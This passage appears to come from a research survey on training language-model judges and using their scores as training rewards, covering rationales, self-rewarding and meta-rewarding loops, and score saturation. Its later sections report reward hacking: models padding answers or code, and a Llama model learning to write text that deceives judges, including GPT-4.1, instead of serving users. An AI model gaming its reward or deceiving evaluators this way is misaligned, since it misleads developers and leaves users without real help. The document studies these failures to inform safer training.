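| Mistral 7B, cross-entropy | 0.890 → 0.872 | 0.429 → 0.463 | 0.279 → 0.480 | 0.488 → 0.557 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cross-entropy | 0.857 → 0.834 | 0.423 → 0.483 | 0.556 → 0.494 | 0.567 → 0.574 |
| Mistral 7B, squared error | 0.932 → 0.931 | 0.567 → 0.593 | 0.483 → 0.555 | 0.623 → 0.650 |
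| Llama-3.1-8B, squared error | 0.918 → 0.917 | 0.541 → 0.650 | 0.614 → 0.639 | 0.642 → 0.675 |

The results conflict most on Feedback Bench, where rationales helped Prometheus a great deal but helped none of the judges that Chiang and colleagues trained. Prometheus's older base model, Llama-2-Chat, is unlikely to explain the difference, because even the small DeBERTa reached 0.835 on the same data without writing anything. Prometheus's 0.668 is the outlier, so the cause is probably something in that training run. Kim and colleagues may have kept settings suited to long rationales. When the target is only a score, each example gives the model very few tokens to learn from, so those settings might leave it undertrained.

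Rationales usually helped outside Feedback Bench. On Vicuna Bench, all five judges in the table did better with them. When responses are familiar, a judge can predict the right label directly from patterns in them, but it may gain more from working through the criteria first when they are unfamiliar.

The results on MT Bench are less clear. Rationales raised Mistral's correlation by 0.20 but lowered Llama's by 0.06 under cross-entropy. The test has only 320 responses, so Llama's drop could easily be chance. Mistral's gain is too large to be easily explained by chance, but most of the improvement in Mistral's average comes from this one small test.

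A judge's performance also depends on which model wrote the rationales it learns from. The judges in the table that were trained with squared error learned from rationales written by an earlier version of the same model. When Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4's rationales with the same loss, Mistral averaged only 0.556, below the 0.623 it reached with no rationales. Training on a stronger model's rationales can therefore be worse than training on none, at least when the judge must later rely on its own reasoning.

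Xu and colleagues did not train separate judges with and without rationales. They trained FARE on a mixture and then asked the same judge to leave the rationale out:

| Test | FARE-8B, without | FARE-8B, with | FARE-20B, without | FARE-20B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five pairwise tests | 69.2% | 66.0% | 72.1% | 72.6% |
| ProcessBench | 63.7 | 63.5 | 73.3 | 84.4 |

The smaller judge was more accurate on pairwise tests when it gave only a verdict. The larger judge lost 11 points without a rationale on ProcessBench, where it has to check a solution step by step. Its base model had learned to reason before every answer, and Xu and colleagues suspect that skipping the reasoning hurts it. But even the larger judge improved without a rationale on one pairwise test, When2Call, from 76.7% to 89.1%. In that test, the judge assesses whether a model was right to use a software tool, ask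 a question or refuse.

Models without judge training seem to benefit more consistently from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench and found that those that reasoned first were about 10 percentage points more accurate and used less than twice the computation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges were generally less reliable on easy comparisons when told to give their decision without an explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models often became much less reliable, but a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly.

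Rationales may also help because they contain information that the rubric leaves out. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used human ratings of short stories. The rubric for complexity gave little more than short labels, such as "somewhat simple" for a 2 and "mostly complex" for a 4. They had a reasoning model rate each story several times and kept the reasoning from an attempt that matched the human score. Training on this reasoning brought judges closer to human raters. They also summarised the reasoning as a more detailed rubric, and adding it to the prompt improved agreement for models they could not train. So part of what a judge learns from rationales is a clearer description of the criteria, which a developer could put in the prompt instead.

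### Does the rationale support the score?

A rationale supports a score only if it describes the response correctly and the score depends on it. Accuracy measures neither. For the first condition, Wang and colleagues developed a measure called *rationale consistency* in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They started with the annotators' explanations in HelpSteer3. GPT-5 split each explanation into separate reasons, dropping vague ones, and Wang and colleagues kept the examples with three to seven reasons. The judge then lists its own top five reasons before choosing between the two responses. Another language model matches them with the human reasons, one to one, and gives each match a value from 0 to 1. If *Sₖ* is the highest possible total for example *k*, and the human gave *nₖ* reasons, then

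$$\text{rationale consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{n_k}$$

The one-to-one rule stops a judge from matching several human reasons with one broad remark. In the advertising example from an earlier section, OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the right response, but o3 matched three of the expert's four reasons (75%) and o3-mini matched none.

The same difference appeared across the 19 models tested. o3 and o3-mini had similar accuracy, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash had about the same accuracy as Gemini 3 Pro but much lower consistency. The best models' consistency was only about 0.4. Changing the model that did the matching made almost no difference, and the ranking of judges was similar on a separate creative-writing set with different annotators.

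The measure counts how many of the human reasons the judge also gave. It leaves out real flaws that the annotator missed, so a judge can score low even when its other reasons are right. The measure is more useful for comparing judges, or the same judge before and after training.

Wang and colleagues made that second comparison for two kinds of RL. One rewarded only the right verdict, and the other used the combined reward described earlier, which also takes the reasons into account.

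| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Combined reward | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Rewarding only the verdict made the judge's reasons worse, although its verdicts earned almost the same reward as those of the judge trained with the combined reward. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.8% before training to 62.0% afterwards. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check also became more common. Wang and colleagues explain that checking details takes effort but hardly affects a reward that depends on a single choice, so training favours cues that take less effort to use.

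The combined reward raised consistency from 25% to 37% and almost eliminated one-sided praise. Most of that gain was on HelpSteer3, the source of the human reasons used in training. On creative writing, the improvement over the untrained model was only 1.4 points, so the judge may have learned more about the kinds of reasons HelpSteer3's annotators give than about how to find flaws in general. The reward for the verdict is still necessary, because when Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its reasons.

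The second condition, that the score depends on the rationale, needs a different test. Chiang and colleagues' experiment with swapped rationales comes close. The same judge was far less accurate after its own rationales than after GPT-4's, so the score is affected by the text before it. But a judge's score can follow from a rationale that is wrong, as in the earlier example where REAL's judge credited the response with advice on delegation that it never gave.

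The explanation can also change in response to things that should not matter. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) kept two summaries of a document the same and changed only the labels attached to them. The labels gave the true source of each summary, swapped the sources, or added an impressive but meaningless badge. One measure covers only cases where the judge gives the same verdict with swapped labels as with no labels. Since the summaries and the verdict are the same, any consistent change in the explanation must come from the labels. They report that explanations often shifted to fit the labels. Asking the judge to record its evidence first, and then to score from those notes without changing them, reduced the effect. Their judges had no special training, but the test would work equally well on a trained judge, and it needs no human explanations.

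## What happens when the judge's scores are used as a training reward?

A judge's mistakes do more harm when another model trains on its scores, because training produces more of whatever the judge overrates. Yuan and colleagues designed EFT for this use, hoping that a model trained on its own grades would also get better at grading. A conventional reward model stays fixed while the model it scores learns.

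### The self-rewarding loop

The loop begins with the Llama 2 model that had learned from both ordinary examples and grading examples. Each round has four steps:

1. A separate chat model writes new prompts, with Open Assistant prompts as examples.
2. The model in training writes four responses to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each response three times with the additive rubric, and a program averages the three scores.
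4. The program pairs the response with the highest average and the one with the lowest, and DPO trains the model on these pairs. If the two averages are equal, the program discards the prompt.

Yuan and colleagues ran two rounds:

| | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs used in the round | n/a | 3,964 | 6,942 |
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
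| Average response length in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| School maths problems solved (GSM8K) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Pairwise accuracy as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, but the responses also became more than twice as long. GPT-4 judged the responses, and language models tend to rate longer answers higher, so some of the gain may come from length alone. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one, and preferred those from the later models, but that comparison did not control for length either.

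The low-scoring responses were essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead added 11,254 responses with a perfect score of 5 to the SFT data, the resulting model did no better than the original, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

### What EFT adds to the loop

Yuan and colleagues ran the same loop from a model trained only on the ordinary examples to isolate the effect of EFT. This model produced 541 pairs in the first round and 429 in the second from the same number of prompts, because the format errors and repeated 4s described earlier often left no best and worst response to pair. The model's answers still improved, but they fell far behind those of the model with EFT, and the gap widened in the second round.

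The model without EFT had about a seventh as much training data in the first round and a sixteenth in the second. The comparison shows that EFT gave the loop more pairs to train on, but not that those pairs were more often in the right order. Testing that would require training both models on equal numbers of pairs.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of their quality, because noise can also break ties. Suppose a judge gives a 4 with probability 0.9, whatever the response. The chance that all 12 scores for a prompt are 4s is 0.9¹², or 28%. About 70% of prompts would still produce a pair, and chance alone would decide which response DPO treated as better.

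*PrivacyAlign* (2026) provides more recent evidence that training a judge can improve the reward. Its judges compare AI agents' responses, which may leak private information. Before training, the judges matched the human preference on only 43 to 52% of pairs, and using one of them as the reward made the agent worse. Training raised their accuracy by 29 to 34 percentage points. However, the strongest reward came from an untrained judge given human annotations for each prompt. Training a judge is still useful, partly because people cannot annotate every prompt.

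*Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compares a model that judges its own answers with a stronger judge, without training either to judge. DPO raised accuracy by 7.7% with the strong judge's scores and by 1.5% with the model's own, while random scores made no difference. On GSM8K, the model's own scores correlated slightly negatively with the strong judge's. A second training method, which fits the full ranking instead of only the best and worst responses, left the self-judged model well below its starting point. Fitting the full ranking probably gives systematic errors more influence, so using only the best and worst responses in the self-rewarding loop may limit the damage from a poor judge.

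### Better judging without new grading examples

The model's pairwise accuracy as a judge rose by three percentage points over the two rounds, even though the DPO pairs contained answers to users and no judgements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model became better at following instructions in general, including instructions to grade a response.

The test contains roughly 500 pairs, so the gain in accuracy is only about 15 pairs. Kendall's tau rose more noticeably, from 0.253 to 0.324. If the accuracy leaves out ties, as in the earlier reconstruction, the judge gave both responses the same score in 56% of pairs before the loop and 49% after, so it separated more responses while becoming slightly more accurate. But people wrote the responses in this test, so the result doesn't show how well the model judged its own.

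Improvement may also slow down because the responses become too similar. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that the model's internal representations of the best and worst responses converge over the rounds. The gradient of the DPO loss shows why this matters:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,w\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y_-\mid x)\big]$$

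The weight *w* is between 0 and 1. As the two responses become alike, the two terms in brackets nearly cancel, and the model has little to learn from. The proposed remedy is to take the preferred and rejected responses from different stages of training.

### Training the judge on judgements of its judgements

The self-rewarding loop never trains the model's judging directly. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds that step by giving the model a third role, as a *meta-judge* that compares two of its own judgements of the same response.

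In each round, an EFT-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes seven responses to each of 5,000 prompts and judges every response 11 times. For each prompt, a program selects the response whose scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. The meta-judge then compares the judgements of that response in pairs, in both orders, and a rating system like the one used for chess players ranks them from the results. DPO trains the model to prefer the top judgement to the bottom one, and also trains it on the usual pairs of answers.

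The method also controls answer length. As the preferred answer, the program picks the shortest one with a score close to the highest. As the rejected answer, it picks the longest one with a score close to the lowest. With this control, average length stayed near 2,000 characters. When the researchers turned it off for one round of ordinary self-rewarding, the win rate rose from 34.6% to 36.1%, but the length-adjusted win rate fell from 34.9% to 34.7%, so the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

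The table compares four rounds of each method, both with length control:

| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | After EFT | Self-rewarding | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 25.5% | 35.5% | 39.4% |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 20.6% | 24.2% | 27.3% | 29.1% |
| Judge's agreement with GPT-4 on 170 fixed pairs | 56.0% | 51.5% | 53.0% | 57.4% |
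| Judge's agreement with GPT-4 on its own best and worst | 55.8% | 61.7% | 64.4% | 64.5% |

Self-rewarding produced most of the improvement in answers, and training the judge added about four points to the win rate. The difference on Arena-Hard is within the margin of error. The evidence for better judging is weaker still. The final judge did barely better than the original Llama model on the fixed pairs, and only as well as the judge without that training on its own best and worst responses. The trained judge had a clear lead on those responses after two rounds, so better pairs early on may explain the better answers. Agreement with human rankings also rose at first, but the gain did not last.

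The meta-judge also developed a bias towards higher scores. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time at first and 98% of the time after one round of training, almost regardless of the response. DPO then made high scores more likely, and the judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. In the last two rounds, the researchers trained the model only on its answers, not its judgements. By then the judge was giving scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although the prompt asked for whole numbers. These fractional scores still let it distinguish between some good answers.

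### When nearly every response gets the top score

High scores cause a similar problem in reinforcement learning. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, point out that GRPO learns from a response's score relative to others for the same prompt. In the form they use, the *advantage* of response *i* is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar{r}}{s}$$

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, and r̄ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If every response gets a 5, every numerator is zero and the judge contributes nothing, even if some responses are much better than others.

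Nearly constant scores can be worse than constant ones. Suppose seven of eight responses get the same score and the eighth gets a slightly lower one. The eighth response then has an advantage of −√7, or about −2.6, and the others have 0.38 each. The size of the gap cancels out of the formula, so a random difference of 0.1 affects training as much as a real difference of three points.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, found this kind of saturation in practice. They trained one model to write plans for programs, which a second, unchanging model turned into code. Half of the reward came from tests of the code. The other half was a quality score for the plan multiplied by how much the plan improved the second model's success rate. When an untrained Qwen2.5-7B judge supplied the quality scores, it gave 573 of 600 plans the maximum score.

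The resulting system solved 51.5% of coding problems, slightly fewer than the 52.3% it solved when the reward came from the tests alone. With a trained reward model in place of the judge, it solved 54.9%. That reward model had learned to tell good plans from deliberately flawed ones for the same problem, which is the distinction GRPO needs. Because this model outputs numbers without a rationale, the result supports training on such comparisons but doesn't show that EFT would work as well.

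Yang and colleagues avoid saturation by showing the judge all the responses at once. The judge compares them in writing, ranks them and then scores them in line with the ranking. They tested this on translations of idioms, slang and technical terms, where the judge had to score an expert's translation above a model's. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 51.3% of pairs when it scored each translation alone and 88.9% when it saw both. Ties counted as errors, so many of the errors in the first condition may be ties, but a tie also gives GRPO no training signal. The drawback is that the scores are comparable only within a group of responses to the same prompt, so developers can't use them to check whether answers meet a fixed standard.

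Developers who want to keep pointwise scores can reduce ties by using the expected score. Liu and colleagues did this with the judges they had trained on gpt-oss-120b's scores.

### Models that learn to please the judge

A judge that separates good responses from bad ones well can still reward the wrong things. Liu and colleagues tested this by using each of their Qwen3 judges as the reward for training other small models. Some judges output only a score, while others reasoned first. gpt-oss-120b, the "gold standard" from which the judges had learned, then scored the trained models' answers to new prompts.

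With every kind of judge, the models eventually earned close to the maximum reward. With judges that only output a score, gpt-oss-120b's own scores for the answers rose at first and then fell, as the models learned to exploit errors in the smaller judge. Larger judges delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and a penalty for drifting too far from the original model did not prevent it either.

The table gives each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on an ordinary test set, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and the outcome of training against it:

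| Judge | Agreement | Did gpt-oss-120b's scores stay high? |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 0.878 | No |
| 14B, score only, with a rubric for each prompt | 0.897 | No |
| 4B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 0.851 | No |
| 8B, reasoning learned by RL alone | 0.860 | No |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then RL | 0.859 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b, then RL | 0.893 | Yes |

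Agreement on a test set did not predict the outcome. The judge with the highest agreement failed, while the 4B judge that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning succeeded despite having lower agreement than three of the judges that failed. A test set contains ordinary responses, but a model in training keeps producing new ones that the judge overrates.

The apparent success was misleading, too. When Liu and colleagues read the answers of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained against the successful 4B judge, they found that it had learned to write text that deceived judges instead of doing what users asked. Its answers also deceived GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training. On Arena-Hard's creative-writing prompts, GPT-4.1 preferred them to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. Adding a warning about such answers to gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not solve the problem.

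One plausible explanation is that a judge that copies a stronger model's reasoning also copies its weaknesses, so a model trained to exploit the judge's weaknesses can also get high scores from the stronger model. A judge that only outputs scores has different weaknesses, and the stronger model can detect when they are exploited. If so, rising scores from the stronger model are poor evidence that a distilled judge is a safe reward, and developers need to check the answers with people or an unrelated test.

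### How laboratories use judges in training

Several laboratories now use judges to train their models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 among the systems trained with rubrics or similar criteria, but notes that developers often document this only in part.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the arrangement closest to the self-rewarding loop. For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek replaced conventional reward models with the model in training, which also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics. RL trains the model to respond and to judge at the same time. DeepSeek says this makes scoring robust and needs few human annotations, but it gives no figures for the judge's accuracy and no comparison with a separate judge.

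NVIDIA trains a separate judge. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), it used RL to turn a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters into a judge. It cited earlier evidence that such judges work better than conventional reward models on unfamiliar responses, and so reduce the risk that the model being trained exploits the judge's errors. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the judge discusses two responses, scores each and then ranks them. NVIDIA compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and gives concise answers a bonus if they are good enough, to stop responses from growing longer during training.

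*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA later changed this method for the model that teaches chat skills to Nemotron 3.5 Super. The judge now compares each response with a fixed one from another model, Gemma 4 31B, so 16 responses take 16 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. NVIDIA also trained the judge to reason more briefly. It replaced the overall score with the average of separate scores for each rubric, which should produce fewer ties because an average can take more values than a single whole number. NVIDIA does not report how much each change helped.

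*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes problems in the Qwen Team's own training. The team built a judge to score web pages from their source code and screenshots, using a checklist averaging 26 items. The judge ranked eight models much as people did, with Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34 to 41% of individual comparisons. Its rewards for individual responses may therefore be unreliable.

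When the team used judges of this kind as the reward, models learned to write longer and longer code, which raised their scores without making the pages better. A second judge scored recordings of a program clicking the page's buttons and filling in its forms. With this judge as the reward, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. Padding the code no longer raised the judge's score, which depended mainly on whether the page worked.

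The Qwen Team argues that any fixed reward eventually fails as the model improves, either because the model learns to exploit it or because nearly every response scores well. It concludes that developers must keep improving the judge alongside the model. In DeepSeek's arrangement, the model judges its own work, so the judge improves automatically, but it may miss the mistakes it tends to make.
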